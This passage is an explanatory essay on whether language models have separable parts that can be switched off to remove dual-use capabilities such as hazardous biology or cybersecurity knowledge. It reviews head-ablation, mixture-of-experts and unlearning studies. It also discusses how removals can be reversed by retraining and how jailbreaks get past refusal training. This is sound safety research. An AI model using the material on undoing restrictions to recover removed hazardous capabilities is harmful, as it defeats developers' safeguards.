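# Designed and emergent modularity as ways to control what a language model can do

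## How a language model divides into parts, and what it takes to restrict a capability

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers train it on a very large body of text, which gives it many capabilities, some of them dual-use. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of cybersecurity knowledge, which can help one person patch a vulnerability and another exploit it. A developer might therefore want a model that lacks one capability and keeps all the others. The most direct way to get one would be to find or build a part of the network that holds only that capability, and switch it off. The question of modularity is whether networks have such parts.

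*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) describes two approaches to modularity in neural networks. One builds separate modules into the architecture. The other looks for separation that emerged during training in a network built without modules. The strictest test is double dissociation, a standard from neuroscience in which damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. A developer who only wants to restrict a model needs just half of this, impairing one capability while sparing others.

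### Inside a transformer layer

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a stack of layers that all have the same structure (GPT-3 has 96 of them). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The residual stream is the channel through which layers pass information to one another, and it does no processing itself.

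Two kinds of component write to it. Attention heads move information between positions in the text: a head works out how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, mixes what it reads from those tokens in that proportion, and adds the result to the current token's vector. The heads of a layer work in parallel, and each adds its own output. Then comes the feed-forward network, which handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer computes

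$$x' = x + \sum_{h} \text{head}_h(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{FFN}(x').$$

Because the layer is a sum, an experimenter can remove one term and still run the rest, a technique called ablation. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, set a head's output to zero and measure how far accuracy falls. They found that zeroing five well-chosen heads cut performance on a skill by up to 60%.

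Ablating an attention head does more than subtract its output from the sum in the residual stream. John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that every later layer takes the altered sum as its input and responds to it non-linearly, so removing one head also changes what all the later components add. The architecture guarantees that a head can be removed, but the other effects of removing it have to be measured. Some newer models also don't use a plain sum. Kimi (2026) describes its K3 model as retrieving selectively from earlier layers instead of accumulating their outputs uniformly.

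### Experts and the router

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model keeps the attention heads and replaces the feed-forward network of a layer with many smaller ones, the experts, of which each token uses only a few. A small learned map, the router, makes the choice. In the notation of Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), whose *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* builds a removal method on it, the layer computes

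$$r(x) = W_r x, \qquad P(x) = \text{softmax}(r(x)), \qquad y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{TopK}(r(x))} g_i(x)\, E_i(x).$$

The matrix $W_r$ has one row per expert, and multiplying it by the token's vector $x$ gives each expert a score. The softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Only the $K$ experts with the highest scores run. Their softmax values, here rescaled to sum to 1 again, are the weights $g_i(x)$, and the layer adds up the experts' outputs $E_i(x)$ using these weights. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $K$ is 2. The softmax gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the first two experts run, with rescaled weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The router repeats this for every token in every MoE layer. Some models add shared experts that run for every token.

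Deleting an expert therefore differs from zeroing a head, which removes a term from the sum without replacing it. If a developer deletes the first expert in the example together with its row of $W_r$ (an excision), the router selects the two highest-scoring experts from the remaining three, and the third expert now runs where it did not before. The excision removes the target capability only if the replacement expert lacks it too.

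Engineers introduced experts to save computation. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) built layers with up to thousands of experts and ran only a handful at a time, to let models absorb more text without a proportional rise in the computation for each prediction. The idea has lasted because an MoE model's total parameters (its learned numbers, or weights) can grow separately from its active parameters, the ones it uses for a given token, as *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) notes. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), runs 8 of the 128 experts in each of its 48 layers per token, so it uses about 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters at a time. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, runs 16 of 896 experts.

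This purpose doesn't require one expert per topic. Shazeer's team found that, without intervention, a router comes to send tokens to the same few experts, which then train faster and receive even more tokens. They therefore added a penalty for uneven use, which spreads tokens across experts regardless of topic. The team did observe experts specializing by syntax and meaning, but this was a by-product.

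### Boundaries and contents

The word "modular" can mean that the architecture separates a unit from the rest of the model, or that someone decided what the unit contains. An attention head is separate by design because it has its own weights and adds its own term to the attention layer's output. An ordinary expert in a mixture-of-experts model is also separate by design. But in both cases training determines what the unit contains, and nobody knows what that is without examining it. Specialization that arises this way is emergent modularity. Designed modularity is separation that the developer builds in through the architecture, the training rule or both. A developer can also design the boundary and let training determine the contents.

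Dividing a network into parts does little by itself to make the parts specialize. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built a network from two halves of 100 neurons each and showed each half its own handwritten digit. The network had to name one digit or the other depending on whether the two were both odd or both even, so the halves needed to exchange only a single bit. They then varied the number of connections between the halves. On two of their three measures, specialization began to rise only when fewer than about 1% of the possible connections were present, and with even a moderate number the halves became entangled. In a later paper, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), they reported that specialization appears only where the features of the environment are separable.

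Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, generated data from known rules, such as different ways of combining two numbers, and trained networks with as many modules as rules. Some networks had to learn which module should handle which rule, while in others the experimenters assigned the rules to modules in advance. The networks with assigned rules did best. Those that had to learn the assignment beat a single undivided network by only a small margin, and their modules often failed to match the rules. In one example, a module never activated while another covered two rules. These are toy networks trained on data that divides cleanly. Web text is harder to divide, since a lesson on exploiting software shares most of its content with a lesson on writing it.

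The parts of a language model range from units whose role someone discovers after training, such as the heads that Bair and colleagues switch off, to modules whose contents are assigned before training. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) falls between the two. It makes all the tokens of a document choose their experts from a shared pool, for example 32 out of 128. Documents mostly keep to one subject, so experts for a subject tend to group, though nobody has labelled any subjects. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) assigns the contents by giving each restricted subject its own small module in every layer and using the label on each training text to determine which module the text updates. There is no learned router, and the developer turns each module off or on with a 0 or a 1.

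That last approach requires someone to label the training data, and Wang and colleagues object that domain labels are often ambiguous, hard to obtain and affected by human bias. Units found after training need no labels, but nothing ensures that a given capability is confined to a few of them.

A capability may be separable even if it does not sit in particular neurons, heads or other units. Saha and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and looked for separate machinery behind two of them. In one type of network, ablating groups of neurons produced no double dissociation (0.00 on their index). After they rotated the activation space so that each new coordinate mixed many neurons, ablating groups of coordinates scored 0.37, and a more flexible linear map raised the score to 0.47. So failing to find a specialized neuron or head does not prove that two functions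 are inseparable, though it does leave the developer without an existing component to delete.

### Five tests of a reliable restriction

Developers today restrict models largely by training them to refuse certain requests and by adding classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. Anthropic acknowledges that neither measure changes the knowledge stored in the model, which is why a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the refusal, can still bring it out. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it without the classifiers. Removal instead tries to take the capability out of the weights. Jin and colleagues say that removal should be thorough and do minimal damage, that authorized users should still get the full model, and that the released version should stay safe through ordinary further training. Separating these requirements and extending them slightly gives five tests: depth, collateral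 loss, persistence, breadth and reversibility.

The usual benchmark for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, had academics and consultants write four-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, so guessing scores 25%. To avoid publishing dangerous instructions, they asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. The original release had 4,157 questions; the version described in *ICCU* (2026) has 3,668, of which 1,273 are in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Models that have not been modified to remove this knowledge do well on the benchmark. The four in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) scored 78 to 86% on biology and 65 to 77% on chemistry.

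Since a model with no relevant knowledge would still get a quarter of the answers right, the raw drop in score understates a removal. Depth is the share of above-chance performance that is gone:

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\text{original} - \text{remaining}}{\text{original} - \text{chance}}.$$

Suppose a model scores 80 before the intervention and 36 after it. With chance at 25, it has lost 44 of its 55 points above chance, a depth of 80%. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) also corrects for chance with a floor of 25%, but divides by the distance from chance to a perfect score. Small differences in depth mean little because the scores themselves are uncertain. The preparedness report gives margins of error of about 2 points on biology and more than 4 on chemistry, and 2 points in this example are almost 4 percentage points of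 depth. A score well below 25 is not a sign of success either, because a model can avoid the right answer that consistently only if something in it still tracks which answer is right, or if it has stopped answering normally.

Collateral loss is whatever the model loses besides the targeted capability. Researchers mostly check it with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 school and professional subjects. An average over so many subjects can hide damage to a few, because a fall of 20 points in two of them lowers the mean by only 0.7. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) therefore also reports scores on harmless subjects closely related to the target, such as college biology and genetics. Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to writing. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) checks whether models have begun to repeat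 themselves by having them write long answers to 500 ordinary requests.

Persistence asks how much of the removal survives later training:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{original} - \text{later}}{\text{original} - \text{remaining}}.$$

If further training raises the invented model's score from 36 to 58, 22 of the 44 points removed are still missing, so the share kept is 50%. This share should be reported with the depth of the removal, because a removal that barely lowered the score can easily keep its full effect.

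When further training restores a model's score, it may have taught the knowledge again or uncovered knowledge that was still there. To distinguish the two, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied unlearning, which changes a trained model's weights so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, to a set of facts unrelated to one another. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest, which the retraining could not have taught. For knowledge from pretraining, the model recovered at least 88% of its original accuracy with every method they tried that left other abilities mostly intact. This ratio isn't corrected for chance, so on four-choice questions even perfect removal would not bring it to zero, but most of the knowledge had clearly been hidden rather than removed. The result also weakens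 the inference Li and colleagues draw from WMDP, that a low-scoring model probably lacks the knowledge it would need to assist an attack. That inference is reasonable for an unaltered model, but much less so for one trained to score low.

How long a removal lasts also depends on who trains the model afterward. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated data is a much milder test than training on the forbidden subject. Roland and colleagues allow their simulated attacker about half a million tokens of training. With much more, they expect that even a model trained on filtered data, the usual standard for real removal, would partly recover the capability.

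Breadth requires that the knowledge be gone however it is asked for. Deeb and Roger test for this by unlearning facts as plain text and then testing them as multiple-choice questions. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* tests more variations. It asks each question directly, indirectly and in reverse, rephrases it, sometimes places other questions before it, and reports the worst case. WMDP uses a single format, so a low score on it is weak evidence of breadth, even if the removal looks deep.

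The last test is whether the restriction can be reversed for authorized users, such as a vaccine laboratory that needs the virology a public model should lack. Li and colleagues proposed serving the altered model to the public and the original to approved users, which works but means maintaining two models, and more if different users need different subjects. A removable part would let one model serve them all. A company that runs the model on its own servers can zero a head or a module for one customer and leave it on for another. But if it publishes the weights with the part still inside, anyone who downloads them can turn the part back on, so for a restricted open-weight release the company must delete the part from the published weights and keep it private.

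## Switching off five attention heads to disable a skill

Bair and colleagues searched ordinary trained models for the attention heads that a skill depends on. They call a head task-specific if removing it greatly reduces performance on one task but has little effect on unrelated ones. For a given skill, they looked for the five heads in a model whose removal hurts that skill most.

The obvious method is a greedy search, in which an experimenter zeroes each head in turn, runs the test each time, leaves off the head whose removal lowers the score most, and repeats. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so finding five heads this way takes 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 runs. Measuring every head once and taking the five worst takes 1,024. Bair and colleagues needed only 100 to 400, because they switched off many heads at a time and then worked out which ones had lowered the score. Their technique, compressed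 sensing, comes from signal processing, where it reconstructs a signal that is mostly zeros from a small number of measurements.

### Finding the heads with a few hundred tests

For example, a model with five attention heads might score 80 with all of them on. Its score drops to 50 with heads 1 and 3 off, 70 with heads 2 and 5 off, and 40 with heads 3 and 5 off, but stays at 80 with heads 1 and 4 off. The losses are 30, 10, 40 and 0 points. If the losses from individual heads add up, all four results are consistent with head 3 contributing 30 points, head 5 contributing 10 and the other three contributing nothing.

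Four measurements cannot determine five unknowns, though, so other answers also fit. Heads 1, 3 and 5 could be worth 10, 20 and 20 points if removing either head 2 or head 4 *raises* the score by 10. Compressed sensing selects the first answer because it needs only two non-zero numbers, whose sizes add up to 40, while this one needs five, whose sizes add up to 70.

The real search does this with a regression called the Lasso. Let $y_i$ be the accuracy in the $i$-th of $m$ tests, and let $\Phi_{ij}$ be 1 if head $j$ was off in that test and 0 if it was on. The unknown $x_j$ is the change in accuracy from removing head $j$, and $b$ is the accuracy with every head on. The regression finds

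$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x,\,b}\; \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(y_i - b - \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\,x_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |x_j|.$$

The first term penalizes a poor fit to the measured scores. The second penalizes the total size of the effects, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. A large negative $\hat{x}_j$ means that removing head $j$ hurts performance, so the five heads to switch off are the ones with the most negative values. In the toy case, $x_3$ would be close to −30 and $x_5$ close to −10.

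The method assumes sparsity and additivity. Sparsity means that only a few heads matter much for the task. Additivity means that removing several heads lowers task performance by about the sum of the drops from removing each one alone, so the regression can treat interactions between heads as noise. If both assumptions hold, the number of tests needed grows roughly as $k \log(N/k)$ for $k$ important heads among $N$. Doubling the number of heads then adds only a few tests, whereas it would double the number that greedy search needs.

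Bair and colleagues ran 100 math tests on Llama-3.1-8B, switching off about 20 heads (2%) in each, so each head was off about twice. A balanced design, in which every head was off equally often, gave steadier estimates than choosing heads purely at random. In one comparison, switching off five heads found by the balanced search lowered the model's score on math word problems by 48.4 points, compared with 47.9 for the one-pass greedy search and 55.4 for the full greedy search.

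The 100 tests cover only one search at settings already chosen, so the real saving is smaller. To choose the settings, the team repeated the search with different numbers of tests and different shares of heads switched off, and kept the settings that did the most damage. They recommend starting with three values of each. Running a new search for each of the nine combinations takes 1,800 tests in total, which is more than the one-pass greedy search needs on this model but still well below 5,120.

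### How much of each skill disappears

Bair and colleagues searched each of six instruction-tuned models, three from the Llama family and three from Qwen 2.5, for the heads responsible for math, code, swearing and rhyming. The models have 1 to 14 billion parameters and 512 to 1,920 heads. The main math test is GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems, and the main coding test is MBPP, which consists of short Python exercises. They found the heads using samples of about 100 questions, then scored the altered models on the full sets. To measure damage to other abilities, they averaged scores on four general benchmarks: HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), ARC Challenge (science questions) and MMLU.

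A model that guesses would score close to zero on GSM8K or MBPP, so depth is the share of the original score that is lost. The following depths are calculated from the scores that Bair and colleagues report after removing five heads.

| Model | GSM8K, before → after | Depth | MBPP, before → after | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9 → 10.1 | 69% | 32.2 → 25.3 | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 → 24.8 | 62% | 46.2 → 35.8 | 23% |
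| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 → 37.8 | 52% | 58.4 → 46.7 | 20% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5 → 31.9 | 50% | 53.6 → 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6 → 22.1 | 73% | 37.6 → 2.7 | 93% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8 → 22.5 | 51% | 36.0 → 0.0 | 100% |

Switching off five attention heads lowers the GSM8K math score by 40.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 60.5 points in Qwen-2.5-7B, while the general average falls by about 1 point in both. Switching off five random heads lowers Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score by only 6.0 points. The effect does not depend on setting the heads' outputs to zero, which can give later layers values that did not occur in training. Replacing each head's output with its average instead still lowered the GSM8K score by 36.3 points.

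Switching off the five heads weakens the model's math skill but doesn't remove it. Llama-3.1-8B still solves 38% of the problems, more than the intact 1B model does, although Bair and colleagues write in a summary for general readers that math performance "collapses" when five of more than a thousand heads are switched off. They note that unlearning aims to remove capabilities reliably, whereas they damage the model to find out which parts of it a skill depends on.

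Removing five heads takes away about a fifth of the MBPP coding score in every Llama model (11.7 points in the 8B one) and more than nine tenths of it in every Qwen model. Llama-3.1-8B seems to have no dominant coding head, since removing the top-ranked one lowers its score by only 1.4 points. The Qwen results may overstate the loss of coding skill. Before any heads are removed, the 14B model scores 36.0, well below the 3B model's 53.6, and it also scores far below the 7B model on GSM8K. Such low scores in a larger model suggest that it was already losing points because of its answer format. A fall to exactly zero in every run could then mean that the model stopped writing code in a form the test accepts. A second coding benchmark would help show whether this happened, but Bair and colleagues report one only for Llama.

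They also conclude that larger models localize skills more strongly, and suggest that extra capacity lets individual heads specialize. Their numbers support this only weakly. Within Qwen, the loss on GSM8K is 31.7, 60.5 and 23.3 points at 3B, 7B and 14B. Within Llama, the loss in points does rise from the 1B model to the larger two, but the 1B model scores only 32.9 to begin with, and the loss as a share of the original score falls with size, from 69% to 52%. The best argument for the claim is that five heads are 1% of all heads in the 1B model but only 0.25% in the 14B model, so an equal loss in the larger model does reflect a more concentrated skill. Even so, model family matters far more than size for code, and six models are a small sample for fitting a trend.

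Results vary most for the language skills. Removing five heads cut swearing by 80.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and by 21.8% in Qwen-2.5-3B. In Qwen-2.5-14B the average cut was 32.6%, with a standard deviation of 30.2 across three random seeds, so some searches found the relevant heads and others mostly missed them. The test counts the swear words a model produces on 12 prompts, half of which were also used in the search, so a model that had only become more likely to refuse would score as if it had lost the ability. Rhyming fell by 17 to 33 points.

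### What the averages leave out

Removing the coding heads from Qwen-2.5-7B lowers its average across the four general benchmarks by 3.7 points, but its HellaSwag score drops much more, from 80.4 to 71.3. All four benchmarks are also multiple-choice, which is a lenient check. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers of a Llama model and retrained it on answers from the intact version. The pruned model regained about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice benchmarks but only 63% on tests where it had to write out a solution. A model without its math heads could have similar losses in long-form writing or multi-step planning that multiple-choice benchmarks don't detect.

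The most informative comparison would be between math and code, which plausibly rely on some of the same components. When Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) looked for math neurons in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, they kept code out of the contrast data because they considered the two skills to overlap. Bair and colleagues' detailed tables omit the effect of removing the math heads on code and of removing the coding heads on math. A developer who wanted to restrict one skill and sell the other would need those results.

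The study does better on breadth, because the heads it finds serve a skill and not just one test's wording. Removing the heads found with GSM8K from Llama-3.1-8B lowers its score on Arithmetic, a set of bare sums, by 60.2 points, more than it lowers GSM8K. Removing the heads found with Arithmetic lowers GSM8K by 37.2 points and the general average by only 0.16. Removing the MBPP heads lowers HumanEval, another set of programming tasks, by 15.9 points. The exception is Llama-3.2-1B, where removing the GSM8K heads wrecks GSM8K but barely affects Arithmetic, which falls from 51.7 to 49.7. In that model, the searches on the two tests share none of their top five heads. The GSM8K heads there don't do calculation, and a developer who tested only on word problems would have wrongly believed that the model had lost most of its math ability.

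### Two heads that carry the numbers

Most of the math effect in Llama-3.1-8B comes from two heads, L15H13 and L16H21 (head 13 in layer 15 and head 21 in layer 16). Removing just these two lowers the GSM8K score by about 35 points. Every version of the search, greedy or compressed, finds both heads.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had already identified what these heads do in the closely related Llama-3-8B. The team gave the model prompts such as "226 − 68 =", replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on a different sum, and checked how the answer changed. L16H21 copies the first number to the final position in the text, where the model must produce its answer. L15H13 copies the second number, and a third head, L2H2, copies the operator. Bair and colleagues found the first two from accuracy scores alone, without looking for any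 mechanism, which is good evidence that their search picks up real structure. The search missed L2H2, but several of the GSM8K lists include L13H18, which Nikankin's team place in the circuit for multiplication.

The feed-forward networks from layer 16 on compute the answer, rather than these heads. Nikankin and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answer off the model's internal state, which worked only at the final position and only from that layer on. Individual neurons in these networks apply rough rules. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the probability of every number in that range. Many such rules together single out the right answer, and about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to account for most of the behaviour.

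This explains why, as Bair and colleagues report, the heads they find are not sufficient for a skill, although they are necessary. When they kept those heads and switched off most of the others, the model performed poorly. Nikankin's team had much more success with a narrower task and a gentler method. They kept six heads and all the feed-forward networks, replaced the output of every other head with its average, and preserved 97% of the model's preference for the right answer in addition, subtraction and division. Multiplication needed 20 heads. GSM8K is far more demanding, since the model has to read a story, decide what to calculate and keep track of several steps.

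To disable a skill, a developer only needs to remove heads that are necessary for it, so it may not matter that those heads aren't sufficient. The trouble is that zeroing L15H13 and L16H21 only cuts off the supply of numbers to the neurons that do arithmetic, and leaves those neurons intact. Siam and colleagues instead deleted neurons in Qwen models specialized for math or code, and removing the 10% of feed-forward neurons most specific to the task destroyed performance completely. Damage to different kinds of component can thus disable a skill, so finding one such component doesn't show that the skill is stored there.

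### Heads that nearly every task needs

The search ranks heads by how much removing them hurts one task, so it also returns heads that every task depends on. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and found them in all three Llama models and two of the Qwen models, always in the first two layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing L1H29 alone lowers the GSM8K score from 78.5 to about 1, both coding scores to zero, and the general average by 37.9 points.

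The altered model breaks down rather than giving ordinary wrong answers. On word problems it often repeats a single sentence of its reasoning. On MBPP it writes the same function for testing prime numbers whatever the exercise asks for, and on HumanEval it prints strings of backticks. The team found that one of the heads, L0H31, attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the start of the text, which may help to stabilize attention elsewhere.

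"Universal" is a slight overstatement. Without L1H29 the model still swears and rhymes as well as before, and without L1H31 it keeps its MMLU score while losing 47.8 points on HellaSwag. But a developer could easily disable these heads by mistake, because a search on the forbidden skill alone would rank them near the top. Bair and colleagues filtered them out by hand before reporting results. They stress that their method returns task-specific heads even though it never searches for them. That is true of the regression, but part of the specificity in the final numbers comes from the filter.

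### Noise, backups and interference

Only the strongest heads in each list are reliable. Bair and colleagues checked how many of the top heads in the one-pass greedy ranking for GSM8K the compressed search also found. With 100 tests, it found half of the top two and a third of the top five. With 300 tests, it found two thirds of the top two and just over half of the top five. They explain that the heads after the first two contribute little to the skill, so their order is mostly noise. Results for the other skills are consistent with this. Across four versions of the search on Llama-3.1-8B, exactly one head appears every time for each of code (L24H31), swearing (L11H2) and rhyming (L0H29). Removing only the top-ranked head cuts swearing by 82%.

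Still, the weaker heads also matter. In one run on GSM8K, switching off the first head lowered the score by 28.1 points, and switching off the next four lowered it by a further 2.6, 3.1, 5.8 and 8.8. Using 300 tests instead of 100 increased the average drop from 40.6 to 52.4 points, so the 100-test search leaves a good deal of removable skill in place.

The additivity assumption creates a different problem, because language models can compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another layer made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same for individual heads across model sizes and families, although the repair is incomplete. If two heads can each do the same job, removing either one leaves the skill intact, and only removing both disables it. With 2%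 of heads off in each test, a particular pair is off together about once in 2,500 tests, so a search of 100 tests will almost never turn off both. The one-pass greedy search also misses such pairs, because it never removes two heads at once.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, measured such interactions directly in Llama-3.1-8B, using MMLU questions on American history. The share of the effect that came from combinations of heads, mainly within the same layer, grew markedly in the deeper layers. A model pruned using their estimates stayed more accurate than one pruned with the Lasso. Bair and colleagues reply that interactions are unnecessary for their purpose. In a comparison, their method lowered GSM8K scores by 41.1 points with 300 tests, about as much as ProxySPEX did with 500 (41.9). But they ran ProxySPEX on a tenth of its original budget and only in layers 14 to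 16, which contain both of the heads that carry numbers. Additivity is a safe assumption when one or two heads dominate, but the comparison provides little evidence about skills with backups, which a developer would find hardest to remove.

Heads can also interfere with each other. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched for up to three heads whose removal *improves* a score, then tested them on questions they had not used in the search. Removing the heads raised the score of SmolLM3, a 3B model, from 70.4 to 83.5 on Arithmetic, and that of Llama-3.2-3B from 47.8 to 53.0 on MBPP. They caution that ablation shows the effect of removing a head, not what the head computes.

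Their theoretical model offers one possible reason why skills settle in single heads. It has three attention heads and learns two tasks, the first of which requires ignoring an input that the second requires using. Training compromises by giving that input half the weight the second task requires. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, if the weights start out very small, gradient descent concentrates each input's influence in one head, and that chance decides which. Removing the head that carries the disputed input then makes the model perfect on the first task and quadruples its error on the second. This result requires that the head carry nothing else, which happens with probability 4/9. Otherwise, the head also carries something useful. The model is far simpler than a real transformer, but it shows how training can concentrate an unwanted skill in one head without keeping useful skills out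 of that head.

### Whether the loss would last

Bair and colleagues did not retrain any of their altered models, so they did not measure whether the skill would stay disabled after further training. This hardly matters when a company runs the model on its own servers, because customers cannot train it. Retraining is the decisive test for a model with published weights, but the available evidence comes from removing parts other than attention heads.

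In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) deleted the half of neurons most closely tied to place names from DistilBERT, a small language model trained to pick out names in text. Its F1 score on the whole task (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, it was back at 0.915. The concept had moved partly into earlier layers and partly into neurons that had already responded to similar words.

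Shrestha and colleagues offer a closer comparison, since they used GSM8K and two of the same models. After they removed a quarter of the layers, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.9 and Qwen-2.5-7B scored 2.1. They then retrained all the remaining weights on GSM8K training problems, with solutions written by the intact models. Llama recovered to 51.5, from an original 79.3, and Qwen to 65.2, from 89.4, so 35% of the loss persisted in Llama and 28% in Qwen. But a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B is eight whole layers, including their feed-forward networks. Deleting five heads would probably be much easier to undo, because it removes only half a percent of the model's heads and none of the neurons that calculate. Retraining would only have to get some of the other 1,019 heads to deliver the numbers.

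## Head removal aimed at hazardous knowledge

Bair and colleagues also ran their head search on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and it had very little effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the five heads found for each subject lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 72.0% in biology, from 53.2% to 50.0% in chemistry and from 45.9% to 43.3% in cybersecurity. Since chance is 25%, the model lost 1%, 11% and 12% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 52% for math word problems. The full greedy search did not produce a large drop either.

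The lists of heads look mostly like noise. Removing only the top-ranked chemistry head *raised* the chemistry score by 1.5 points. L31H14, a head in the model's last layer, recurs most often. It appears in three of the four lists for biology, three of the four for cybersecurity and two of the three for simple sums. Since it appears for such different subjects, it probably helps the model settle on an answer and is unlikely to hold knowledge of any of them.

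Removing one head, L1H29, sharply lowers this model's WMDP score, but L1H29 is the universal head, and removing it also lowers the math score to about 1.

Attention heads may be the wrong place to look for this kind of knowledge. Bair and colleagues define a capability as a behaviour that doesn't rely solely on facts or memorization, and WMDP largely tests facts. Earlier research on how models recall facts points mainly to the feed-forward networks.

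### Heads that serve a question format

In each of the two smaller Llama models, by contrast, the searches for all three subjects led to the same one or two heads, and removing a single head lowered every WMDP score to about chance. The table gives scores before and after removing one head, calculated from the changes that Bair and colleagues report.

| Model and head | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | MMLU | ARC Challenge | GSM8K |
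|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, L0H14 | 64.5 → 23.4 | 45.1 → 24.8 | 40.7 → 25.6 | 60.4 → 23.7 | 46.4 → 46.8 | 65.7 → 64.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, L0H16 | 64.5 → 24.4 | 45.1 → 26.2 | 40.7 → 25.6 | 60.4 → 24.5 | 46.4 → 46.8 | 65.7 → 66.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, L0H22 | 56.5 → 26.0 | 43.6 → 26.0 | 36.4 → 22.4 | 45.9 → 24.6 | 38.1 → 38.0 | 32.9 → 34.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, L1H31 | 72.5 → 72.6 | 53.2 → 52.8 | 45.9 → 46.2 | 68.0 → 67.8 | 55.2 → 22.4 | 78.5 → 1.3 |

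Removing L0H14 from the 3B model restricts WMDP with a depth of about 100% in every subject, but it also reduces accuracy to chance on MMLU, which covers history, law and mathematics as well as biology. WMDP alone would therefore make the removal look like a perfect restriction. Bair and colleagues conclude that these are "knowledge-based multiple-choice" heads, which are used to answer a type of question, whatever its subject.

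Even "knowledge-based" seems too broad, because ARC Challenge also consists of multiple-choice science questions, yet its scores hardly move in the smaller models. This is probably because the tests are scored differently. In the software that Bair and colleagues used, MMLU and WMDP normally list four lettered options and check which letter the model gives the highest probability, while ARC compares the probabilities of the answers written out in full. To get a lettered question right, a model has to recall the fact, match it to an option and produce that option's letter. A model that can no longer do the last two steps scores 25% even if it can still recall the fact. The last row of the table fits this explanation, because removing L1H31 from the 8B model ruins its ARC score but leaves its scores on both lettered tests intact.

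The position of the three heads in the smaller models also makes it unlikely that they store knowledge of virology. All three are in the first layer, where a head can read only the tokens themselves, before any feed-forward network has processed them.

The breadth test is meant to catch this kind of failure. A developer could give the altered model the WMDP questions without answer letters, or ask for a written answer, and see whether the knowledge came back. Bair and colleagues do not report doing so, so it is an inference, though a strong one, from the ARC results and the heads' position that the hazardous knowledge survived. A check for collateral loss would also have revealed a problem here, since MMLU scores collapsed, but it would miss a head that served only some peculiarity of the WMDP questions.

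Bair and colleagues suggest that heads for specific knowledge may emerge only in larger models, but their results give this little support. They found no format heads of this kind in the 8B model, but removing its best subject-specific heads lowers its score by at most 3.2 points. They also report WMDP results for only three models, all from the Llama family.

### Layers that make up for a loss

A small drop after an ablation does not prove that the removed part was unimportant, because the rest of the model may have compensated. McGrath and colleagues measured this compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts. They gave it 1,209 prompts, such as one asking which sport a named athlete plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on a different prompt. They tracked the logit of the model's preferred answer, which is the token's raw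 score before the softmax turns scores into probabilities.

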